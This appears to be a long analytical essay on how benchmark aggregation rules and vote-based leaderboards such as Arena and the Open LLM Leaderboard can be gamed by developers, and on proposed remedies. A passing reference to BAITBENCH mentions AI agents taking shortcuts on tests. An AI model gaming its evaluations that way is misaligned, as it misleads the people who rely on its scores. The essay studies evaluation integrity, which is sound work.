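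Patwardhan and colleagues also price every task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage in that occupation. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which expert graders judge the model's work to be as good as a professional's or better, and it does not use these prices. Although pay determines which occupations are in the benchmark, each occupation has the same number of tasks and so gets 1/44 of the weight, whatever its total pay.

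Weighting tasks by price would make the score less precise. Suppose a test has ten tasks worth $2,400 each and 90 worth $60 each. The ten expensive tasks would get 82% of the weight. If results on the tasks were independent and equally variable, the weighted score would be only as precise as a plain average over 15 tasks. A developer would also have good reason to concentrate on the ten expensive tasks.

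Choosing occupations by total pay leaves out valuable work that earns little or nothing, such as caring for a relative. GDPval also excludes physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people. Even for paid work, wages are a poor guide to the value of doing the work better. Checking a prescription for a dangerous drug interaction may take a pharmacist two minutes, but missing one can kill the patient. Workers and employers may also disagree about whether automating a well-paid task is good.

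### Letting each user choose

A leaderboard could avoid choosing between these values by letting readers set their own weights, as one interactive tool based on users' votes already does. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this has a statistical drawback. The argument applies even if the questions stay secret, because developers learn about a test from the scores they get back.

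When a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps whatever seems to work, some versions will score well by luck, and the developer will gradually adapt to the quirks of the test's particular questions. A leaderboard with one fixed score can limit this by publishing a result only when a model clearly beats the previous record, so that the developer learns almost nothing from most submissions.

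With several possible weightings, far more submissions can be record-breakers. Imagine three models submitted in turn, with these error rates on two tasks.

| | Task 1 errors | Task 2 errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second model | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third model | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Under equal weights, the third model sets no record, so the leaderboard doesn't need to include it. But it is the best model so far for a user who cares only about task 2. A leaderboard useful to this user has to include some information about the model, which tells the model's developer more about the test.

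Allouah and Duchi prove how fast a test must grow with the number of submissions to remain reliable in the worst case. With a fixed number of tasks, the number of questions required grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users can choose any weights and the number of tasks grows in proportion to that logarithm, the number of questions required grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

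They also attacked saved results from four real benchmarks. Each fake submission combined the same two language models, using a random rule to choose which model answered each question. In one setting, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. After thousands of submissions, the attacker combined the rules that had looked promising by majority vote. The table shows how often this final combination ranked first on the questions used for feedback but not on held-out questions.

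| Benchmark | Single score | Task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final combination never ranked first on the held-out questions, so all these wins were false. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than an ordinary developer would make. Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often normal development runs into the problem. A single score was also unsafe on three of the four benchmarks.

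To reduce false winners, a leaderboard that already publishes every task score would have to withhold some results or use more questions. Removing the controls for setting weights would not help, because anyone can download the scores and reweight them. Requiring larger improvements before publishing also helps, although a high threshold can hide real progress. On HELM Capabilities, a minimum improvement of half a point cut the false-winner rate to 66.8% with task scores and 8.4% with a single score.

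### Who should choose the weights

A company choosing a model for its own use should set its own weights, since it knows what it needs and bears most of the consequences if it chooses badly. A public score that guides training affects many more people, including workers whose jobs change and patients whose doctors use AI. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their worker-based values leave out consumers, students and scientists, as well as safety and long-term innovation.

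Letting users choose the weights does not give everyone an equal say either. If a developer's income from each customer rises in proportion to the score under that customer's weights, the developer is rewarded for raising the score under the average of all customers' weights, with each customer counted in proportion to spending. If ten hobbyists each spend $20 and care only about creative writing, while one company spends $10,000 and cares only about programming, programming gets 98% of the weight.

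Developers are the least suitable to set the weights of a public benchmark, because they can favour what their own models do well. A developer's benchmark isn't necessarily biased, though. OpenAI's GDPval results ranked a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, first. Still, outsiders can check the weights more easily if the developer publishes its reasons for them before seeing the scores.

A public leaderboard could reasonably offer a short, fixed menu of weightings, such as one based on worker surveys, one on use and one on wages. People affected by AI could help choose them, and the leaderboard could show which models rank highly under all of them. A short menu would also limit the statistical drawback of offering several weightings. Allouah and Duchi's bounds imply that the number of times a submission can set a clear record grows at most in proportion to the number of weightings, however many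 tasks the benchmark has. Users with unusual needs would have to test models themselves.

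## How few tasks a developer must train on to reach first place

A developer may need to train for only a few tasks to reach first place in a suite of many. The number depends partly on the aggregation rule. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate this number by treating benchmark-specific training as bribery in an election. The tasks are voters, the models are candidates, and each task's scores determine its ranking of the models. Training a model on a task's test data is like paying a voter to move one candidate up the ballot and leave the others in the same order.

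### Closing the gap to the leader

Under the arithmetic mean, the cheapest plan is easy to find. Let m be the number of tasks, Δ the gap between the leader's mean score and the target model's, and G1, G2 and so on the most the target could gain on each task, from largest to smallest. The developer needs the smallest number of tasks, k, for which

G1 + G2 + ... + Gk ≥ m · Δ

Suppose there are ten tasks, and the target model averages 70 while the leader averages 76. Closing the six-point gap takes 10 × 6 = 60 extra points. If the target model's two largest possible gains are 40 and 30 points, training on those two tasks adds 70 points and raises its average to 77, which puts it in first place with no improvement on the other eight tasks.

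The median and pairwise majority limit how much a developer ever has to do. A model with perfect scores on half the tasks has a median at least as high as any rival's, and no rival can beat it on more than half the tasks. (Gordienko and colleagues count ties as enough, and take the higher of the two middle scores as the median when the number of tasks is even.)

The mean win rate has no such limit. Suppose a model in a large field scores 50 on every task, the leader averages 75, and training on a task produces a perfect score of 100. Under the mean score, the model trails by an average of 25 points per task and gains 50 on each task it trains on, so it can catch the leader by training on half the tasks. Suppose also that the model beats half its rivals on each task and the leader beats 95% of its own. Under the mean win rate, the model trails by 45 percentage points per task and gains 50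 on each task where training puts it first, so it needs to train on nine-tenths of the tasks.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the minimum for every model in two sets of results. One was HELM's run of MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects. The other came from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks a target model needs.

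| Target models | Arithmetic mean | Median | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all 22 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 44.5 |
| MMLU, top 6 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 18 | 21 |
| BBH, all 4,507 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| BBH, top 1,127 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 18 |

On MMLU, the mean looks even weaker when we count questions instead of subjects. The typical target needs training on only 16% of the questions to reach first place under the mean, compared with 60% under the mean win rate. All four rules weight the subjects equally here, so the developer can save effort by choosing subjects with few questions.

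### A hard problem that a laptop can solve

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest such set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

NP-hardness gives little protection in practice, because it describes how the work grows in the worst case as the problem gets larger, and real leaderboards are small enough to solve exactly. Gordienko and colleagues ran their whole analysis, including the statistical tests, on a laptop in about two hours. A developer also doesn't need the optimal plan. When all tasks take equal effort to train on, a known fast method finds a set of at most one and a half times the minimum plus one, so if the minimum is ten tasks, it finds at most 16. A developer who can afford it can skip the calculation and train on every task.

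To plan this way, a developer needs to know its rivals' scores on each task. Leaderboards commonly publish these scores, and withholding them would make the results less useful to honest readers.

### Models that are already close

The typical target model on BBH has thousands of rivals and little chance of reaching first place, so the figures for strong models matter more. For a model in the top quarter, a developer must still train on at least twice as many tasks to reach first place under the mean win rate as under the mean.

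The rules differ little in how many models need five tasks or fewer to reach first place. On MMLU, of the 21 models not already in first place, two need five or fewer under the mean, one under the median and none under pairwise majority or the mean win rate. These counts are too small to say much about the rules.

On BBH, the same group has 44 models under the mean, 47 under the median, 22 under the mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Each count is about 1% of the field or less. Switching from the mean to the mean win rate would halve the group. Pairwise majority would shrink it further, even though the developer of a typical model could manipulate it much more easily.

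### Perfect scores and no side effects

The calculations assume that training on a task brings a perfect score on it, does not lower scores on other tasks and prompts no response from rivals. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the first two assumptions to favour the developer.

Assuming perfect scores also exaggerates the difference between the rules. In the earlier example, suppose training takes the model to 80 on a task instead of 100, and 80 is just enough for first place on that task. Under the mean win rate, the developer must still train on nine-tenths of the tasks, because first place counts the same at 80 as at 100. Under the mean, the developer must now train on five-sixths of the tasks instead of half, because training raises each task's score by only 30 points. With realistic gains, the mean may therefore be nearly as hard to manipulate as the mean win rate.

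Training on only a few tasks can also fail if it lowers scores on the others. In the ten-task example, the developer gained 70 points and needed 60. If the model loses one point on each of the other eight tasks, it still wins, with an average of 76.2. If it loses two points on each, its average is 75.4 and it stays second.

Fine-tuning sometimes seems to have large side effects. When Hugging Face relaunched its leaderboard, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B ranked second overall despite scoring only 4.9 on the science questions of GPQA, where the version without that tuning scored 19.7. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge.

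The number of tasks is also a poor measure of effort for a benchmark like MMLU. Its 57 subjects come in one public dataset, so a developer willing to cheat could train on all of them almost as easily as on 16. The number is a better measure for a suite of separate benchmarks with different formats and sources, although one kind of training may still raise many scores at once.

### Practising for the format

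*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, which have not been tuned for chat, according to whether they were trained before or after November 2023. By then, developers had begun to report adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

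The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, this training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap between newer and older models fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reproduced the original gap in a controlled experiment using only the older models, which they compared with copies that had received the extra training. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When both groups received further training, almost all of the difference disappeared.

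The newer models had learned, among other things, how to answer multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally test a base model by checking which answer text it assigns the highest likelihood, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant advantage on either test in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When the researchers instead removed the options from MMLU and compared the likelihood of each answer text, the newer models' lead there fell from 6.8 points to 0.8, so most of the MMLU gap did not come from greater knowledge.

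I find the evidence for GSM8K less clear. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. If the newer models really were better at mathematics, giving every model the same training could erase that advantage too. The models are also now old, though the researchers found similar results for 36 chat models and on five harder benchmarks.

This research underlies the tune-before-test proposal that Chen and colleagues analysed. A later version, described in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), needs no separate training set. It trains each model on one randomly chosen example, then applies reinforcement learning on the benchmark's remaining questions, which also serve as the final test. After this training, model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, which had differed, were much more similar.

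A developer can improve on dozens of the tasks in a composite score by practising their common format. If most of the tests in a suite are multiple-choice, the developer benefits from that practice many times over under any of the four rules.

### What happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Anyone could submit a model to the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and Hugging Face evaluated more than 7,000 models within about a year. After Hugging Face removed DROP, the leaderboard averaged scores from six benchmarks, so a 30-point gain on one benchmark raised a model's average by five points.

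By June 2024, Hugging Face saw signs that some newer models had trained on benchmark questions or very similar data. It named GSM8K and TruthfulQA, because some fine-tuning datasets included them. Some developers may have done this by accident, since someone who downloaded such a dataset to improve a model could have raised its score without knowing why.

Some top-ranked models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of several models into one). Hugging Face called them fascinating, but noted that many of the models it had evaluated were little used. Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks, added a hand-picked list of notable models and let users vote on which submissions to test first.

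On the new tests, some models with high GSM8K scores scored close to zero on the hardest problems in MATH. Contamination is one possible reason, but MATH is also much harder and requires a strict answer format, and some chat models lost points for wordy answers. Five of the old top ten, including Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Smaug-72B, kept fairly stable positions.

The research firm SemiAnalysis had already accused the leaderboard of "tricking" the open-source movement into building models that were useless in practice. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, written by someone involved in the leaderboard's early days, quotes this criticism and grants that there is some truth in it, but calls the impression of total uselessness damaging. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had retired, without giving a reason.

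The episode is good evidence that publishing an average leads some developers to build models to score well on it, but it is weaker evidence about large companies, which have paying customers and much more to lose from a model that disappoints them.

### Where cheating begins

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it malpractice to train on a benchmark's own test questions, but acceptable, or at least unavoidable, to practise on similar questions from elsewhere. They compare such practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

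The line is harder to apply than it sounds. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, describes three ways for test information to leak into a model. Training and test examples may share a source, training data may contain near-copies of test examples that a search for identical text misses, or a developer may repeatedly check its model against the same held-out questions. Allouah and Duchi studied the third.

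Developers can check whether their training tasks copy test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. The comparison covers identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can catch reused questions, but it doesn't prevent a developer from writing new tasks to train the skills on the test.

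A developer can also change the test conditions without training on anything, as OpenAI did with o1 in the case Reiter criticised. These distinctions matter more for assigning blame than for reading the leaderboard, because a model that has practised the format can overtake a better one whether or not its developer broke a rule.

### Choosing data by the average

Ordinary tuning often starts with the choice of training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive experiments scored on benchmarks. The K2 Team and the Allen Institute have since used benchmark scores to choose their data mixtures too. None of this involves training on test questions.

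Developers can also select models by their headline score after training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let a few developers test many private versions and release only the best. But Chatbot Arena's score is not an average over tasks.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) tests what happens when benchmarks directly guide data selection. The researchers found the web documents that most resembled example questions from a benchmark, then trained a simple classifier to pick out similar documents from a much larger pool, keeping the top 10% of the text. The next table shows accuracy for 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on data chosen for a different target.

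| Data chosen to resemble | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 54.1% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 53.0% | 25.3% | 56.9% |
| TriviaQA | 50.4% | 42.2% | 48.8% | 58.7% |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

Each model trained on data chosen for a single benchmark did best on that benchmark and much worse on some others. The model trained on data chosen for HellaSwag was barely better than guessing on MMLU. Choosing data for all ten benchmarks gave the best average and avoided the worst losses.

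Data selection also helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. On one pool of text, models trained on data selected for all ten benchmarks needed about a tenth of the computing power to match the ARC-Easy accuracy of models trained on unfiltered data, but more than half to match their WinoGrande accuracy. An equal-weight average therefore gives a developer more reason to look for data that helps with tests like ARC-Easy, regardless of how much those tests matter to people.

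The researchers then did larger training runs and tested the resulting models on 39 other benchmarks. They compared these with models trained using an existing filter from DCLM, a project on selecting web text. DCLM's creators had chosen the filter's examples partly by trying them out on benchmarks.

| Data selection | Average of the ten | Average of the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's filter | 64.8% | 46.3% |
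| Chosen to resemble the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Chosen to resemble the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |

A developer that judged by the ten-benchmark average would choose the data in the last row and lose about two points on the other 39 benchmarks. The ranking was the same on a second pool of text. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers selected documents using the benchmarks' training questions wherever these existed, and in a smaller trial, using the test questions instead changed the average by only 0.1 points.

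## How leaderboards built on user votes weight prompts, people and models

Arena, the best-known leaderboard built on user votes, gets its questions from the public, whereas most benchmarks use questions that somebody chose. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer, or marks the two as tied or both bad. The site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena until January 2026.

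Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a user prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 1,450 should beat one rated 1,400 in about 57% of votes. Arena picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* explains, this method accounts for the strength of a model's opponents, unlike a plain win rate. It can also compare two models that have never been matched against each other, through the opponents they share.

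Each vote is an item in Arena's scoring. Arena adjusts for some models appearing more often than others but makes no such adjustment for prompts, so a topic counts in proportion to the votes it receives. Suppose a model wins half its votes overall, and its developer can raise its win rate by ten percentage points on one kind of prompt. If those prompts make up 30% of the votes, the overall win rate rises by three percentage points and the rating by about 21 points. If they make up 1%, the rating rises by less than one point.

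### Whatever people happen to ask

In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% concerned programming and AI, which probably reflects who uses the site more than what the wider public needs. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, yet users picked a winner for 79% of them. Another 205 were versions of a popular trick question, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

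The greetings and the strawberry question together account for only about 1% of the votes, so they matter much less to a developer than programming prompts, which make up a large share. Their share varies over time, though. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024, found that people often ask trick questions when a new model comes out. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day, but that share fell sharply in the week of an update to GPT-4o. Some form of "hi" made up 2.1% of that data.

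Arena tightened its treatment of repeated prompts in July 2025 and now keeps only a limited number of votes on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), this removes about 10% of all votes. The log doesn't include the rankings before and after the change, so its effect on them is unknown. When Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely changed.

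Changes to the website can alter the weights much more than removing greetings does. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. They come from people in the middle of a conversation, whose prompts tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding. Arena welcomed the extra votes because they make the ratings more precise, but they also make coding count for more, so a model that is good at coding could gain rating points without improving.

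In the new votes, users also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena estimates both biases and removes their effects from the ratings.

### Long answers, bold type and correct answers

Arena had already used this technique to correct for writing style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the length term accounts for that advantage, and a wordy model's rating falls.

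The feature for length is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens therefore differ by only 2%, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 33%. The table shows how the correction changed the ranks of five models in August 2024. Models with overlapping margins of error could share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
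|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Answer length had the largest effect on votes, about eight times that of lists, the next largest. Yet correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus more than correcting for length alone did. Long answers tend to have more headings and lists, so the effects are hard to separate.

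The correction reduces the reward for padding an answer, but it may also take away credit that a model deserves. As LMSYS acknowledges, an answer that shows its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better. A randomised experiment that varied only the length would help separate the effect of length from that of quality. The correction also covers only the features that are measured. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emoji and emotional tone. In August 2025 Arena made an exception for its web search leaderboard and returned to uncorrected ratings, because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

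Even on mathematics questions with a definite answer, users vote partly on presentation. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to such questions and kept the 2,143 votes on which the two agreed. In 23% of these, only one answer was right, and users chose it 74% of the time. In 67%, both were right, but users still picked a winner more than half the time. A developer whose model already gets the mathematics right can therefore gain more votes by improving its explanations. Better explanations may be useful to readers, but rewarding them makes the rating a poor measure of mathematical ability.

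In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that also uses signals from people's behaviour, such as whether they download a file or have to correct the model. One signal originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model could earn this credit only after making a mistake, so more mistakes gave it more chances. Arena changed the rule in September to count every turn it could judge. In October it made a similar change to a measure of how quickly agents recovered from failed commands.

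### Different prompts, different winners

Jung and colleagues divided the prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models by win rate in each. The rankings for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage each correlated with the overall ranking at more than 0.93. The correlation was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

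None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Small categories give noisy rankings, which lowers their correlation with the overall ranking, but MiniMax-M1's mathematics record is far too lopsided to be luck.

These differences give developers uneven incentives. Data processing is a small part of the traffic, so a company that makes its model much better at data processing gains little in the overall ranking, even if that is what many of its customers pay for.

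Jung and colleagues built an interactive tool that lets users select categories of prompts, choose how much weight each gets and see the models reordered. Users can also read real prompts from any category, which helps because a label like "education" may cover school homework or graduate research. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a team building a tutoring app excludes software prompts and gives more weight to explanations suited to the audience. The team finds that one model is strong in mathematics and physics and another is more consistent across subjects.

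Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI models tried the tool. Interviews with them can show that it makes a ranking easier to understand, but not that it leads to better choices of model. Giving a category more weight doesn't add votes to it, so if someone gives half the weight to a category with 200 votes, half of their ranking depends on those 200 votes.

The mix of voters matters as well as the mix of prompts. The published votes don't identify who cast them, and one person can vote many times, so outsiders cannot reweight the voters to match the general population. The mix of voters matters most when the answer depends on people's values. Jung and colleagues found 81 decided votes on political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other set out several views. The answer that took a side won 54%, too close to an even split to show a preference.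 A different group of voters could have produced quite a different result.

### A few rankings instead of one

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, propose publishing a handful of rankings. They used about 89,000 decisive votes and 19,000 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted an overall ranking and separate ones for languages, language families, kinds of task and combinations of these, then searched for a small set that would represent most voters.

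In one paper, a ranking covers a vote if it gives the model that won the vote at least a chosen probability of winning. At the threshold the paper highlights, the overall ranking covers 21% of votes. Five rankings together cover more than 96%, since a vote counts if any one of them covers it.

That comparison makes the five rankings look much better than they are, because nobody has to say in advance which one applies to a vote. Any ranking with wide gaps between models, paired with its exact reverse, would cover every decisive vote even if people had voted at random, because one of the two would strongly favour whichever model won. Moondra and colleagues also scored their rankings on the votes they had used to fit them. Some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, and a ranking fitted to so few votes can match them closely by chance.

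They also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another user chose the opposite winner for the same two models. This is less striking than it looks, because 72% would also cancel if the votes for every pair of models split 64 to 36. Such a split could happen when everyone has the same tastes and the models are close in quality.

Their evidence on language is more useful. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The other models in the top five also moved by several places on average from one language family to another. Some of this movement must be noise. A fairer test would fit a ranking for each language on some of the votes and measure how well it predicts the rest.

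Separate rankings by language would be useful even if five rankings don't represent 96% of voters. Under a single ranking, a developer gains almost nothing by improving its model in a language with 1% of the traffic. If that language had its own ranking, the developer could compete for first place in it. Arena did something similar in November 2025, when it added rankings for eight occupational fields, such as law and medicine, and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts.

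### Testing many versions in private

In early 2025, developers tested unreleased model variants on Arena under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Even identical variants receive different ratings by chance. If the ratings of ten identical variants each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. To test this on the site, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

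Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. This is true, but a developer can still choose the luckier score. Arena's stronger reply is that the advantage is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests much larger gains, but its simulation depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another.

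Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that large companies test more because they build more models.

After new votes have removed the advantage of luck, a developer still gains from having chosen the variant that best suits Arena's voters. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but whether it is depends on how closely the site's voters and prompts match the people who will use the model and the prompts they will write. A developer could choose a variant that is better at the most common prompts and worse at rare but important ones, and that variant's rating would stay high however many votes came in.

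In spring 2025, Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 in Arena's leaderboard from the one it released. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a custom model optimised for human preference, according to a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025). In a podcast extract that Willison also quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that ranked near the top. He added that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower.

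Private testing also gives developers data to train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, partly because Arena showed their models more often. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment still shows that training on this mix of prompts can raise a score on similar prompts without much general improvement, but given these limits, it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site.

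Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows developers to test several variants and receive the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score. Publishing every score would show readers how many variants a developer tested before reaching first place, though it might discourage developers from testing early versions.

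### Entering near-copies

A developer can also benefit from luck by publicly releasing several nearly identical models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this under the deliberately favourable assumption that all voters have the same tastes and vote exactly according to the Bradley–Terry model. Even then, the ranking is partly random because the number of votes is limited.

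Hays and colleagues identify two effects of adding a copy of a model to a leaderboard. The copy gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. If a model has a 30% chance of coming first and its copy has an independent 30% chance, the developer's chance rises to 51%. The copy also competes against every other model, which can shift their ratings up or down. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect is small when each pair of models has many votes, so copying benefits a developer whose model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first.

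Luck matters more when ratings are close. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the leading model beat the 20th-ranked one in only 58% of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes with the most influence on first place. In one case, according to MIT News, removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed the leader. On a platform with expert voters and better prompts, it took 83 of 2,575. These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader.

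Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models, and the leaderboard compares this order with the votes. If the two differ, all the models concerned get the lowest of their scores.

Suppose a developer enters model X and a copy, and ranks X first. If X scores 1,440 and the copy gets a lucky 1,460, the copy's score is lowered to 1,440. If X scores 1,460 and the copy 1,440, the scores stand. Either way, the developer's best score is the one X earned, so the copy doesn't provide a second chance at a higher score. The copy can still affect the ratings slightly as a competitor. Hays and colleagues prove that the most a developer can gain by entering copies shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve the limit.

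If developers rank their models correctly, the method also makes the overall ranking more accurate, because it uses information that the votes lack. In simulations, it still helped when developers made some mistakes. However, if a developer mistakenly ranks a strong model below a weaker one, the strong model's score drops to the weaker one's.

The method applies only to models that developers enter publicly, so it would not stop a company from testing 27 variants in private and then entering one. It also does not deal with copies of somebody else's model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that such copies could move a model by up to 15 places, because Bradley–Terry ratings behave much like the Borda count.

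### Why a win rate can favour similar models

Donahue and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* that win rates push developers towards similar models even when nobody games the system. A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is, so a developer can do well with a model that is a little better than its rivals at everything. But users with several models to choose from may gain more from one that is excellent where the others are weak.

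The invented example below has equal numbers of coding and writing prompts. An existing model gives answers worth 40 out of 100 on coding and 20 on writing. A new developer can build either a slightly improved copy or a writing specialist. The last column assumes that users choose the better of the old and new models for each prompt.

| New model | Coding | Writing | Win rate against existing model | Average quality users get |
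|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved copy | 41 | 21 | 100% | 31 |
| Writing specialist | 30 | 90 | 50% | 65 |

The developer would build the copy to maximise its win rate, but users would get much more from the specialist. Donahue and Raghavan instead propose a weighted win rate that gives more credit for better answers. If each win earned the quality score of the winning answer, the copy would average 31 points per prompt and the specialist 45, so the developer would choose the specialist.

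Arena could not make this change with its current votes alone. A vote for A over B shows that the user preferred A, but not whether A was excellent or merely less bad. The site would have to ask users how good each answer was or use a separate grader, which developers would then have a reason to please. It is also unclear how much win rates have contributed to similarity so far, since the convergence that Raman and colleagues found in Arena ratings may have other causes.
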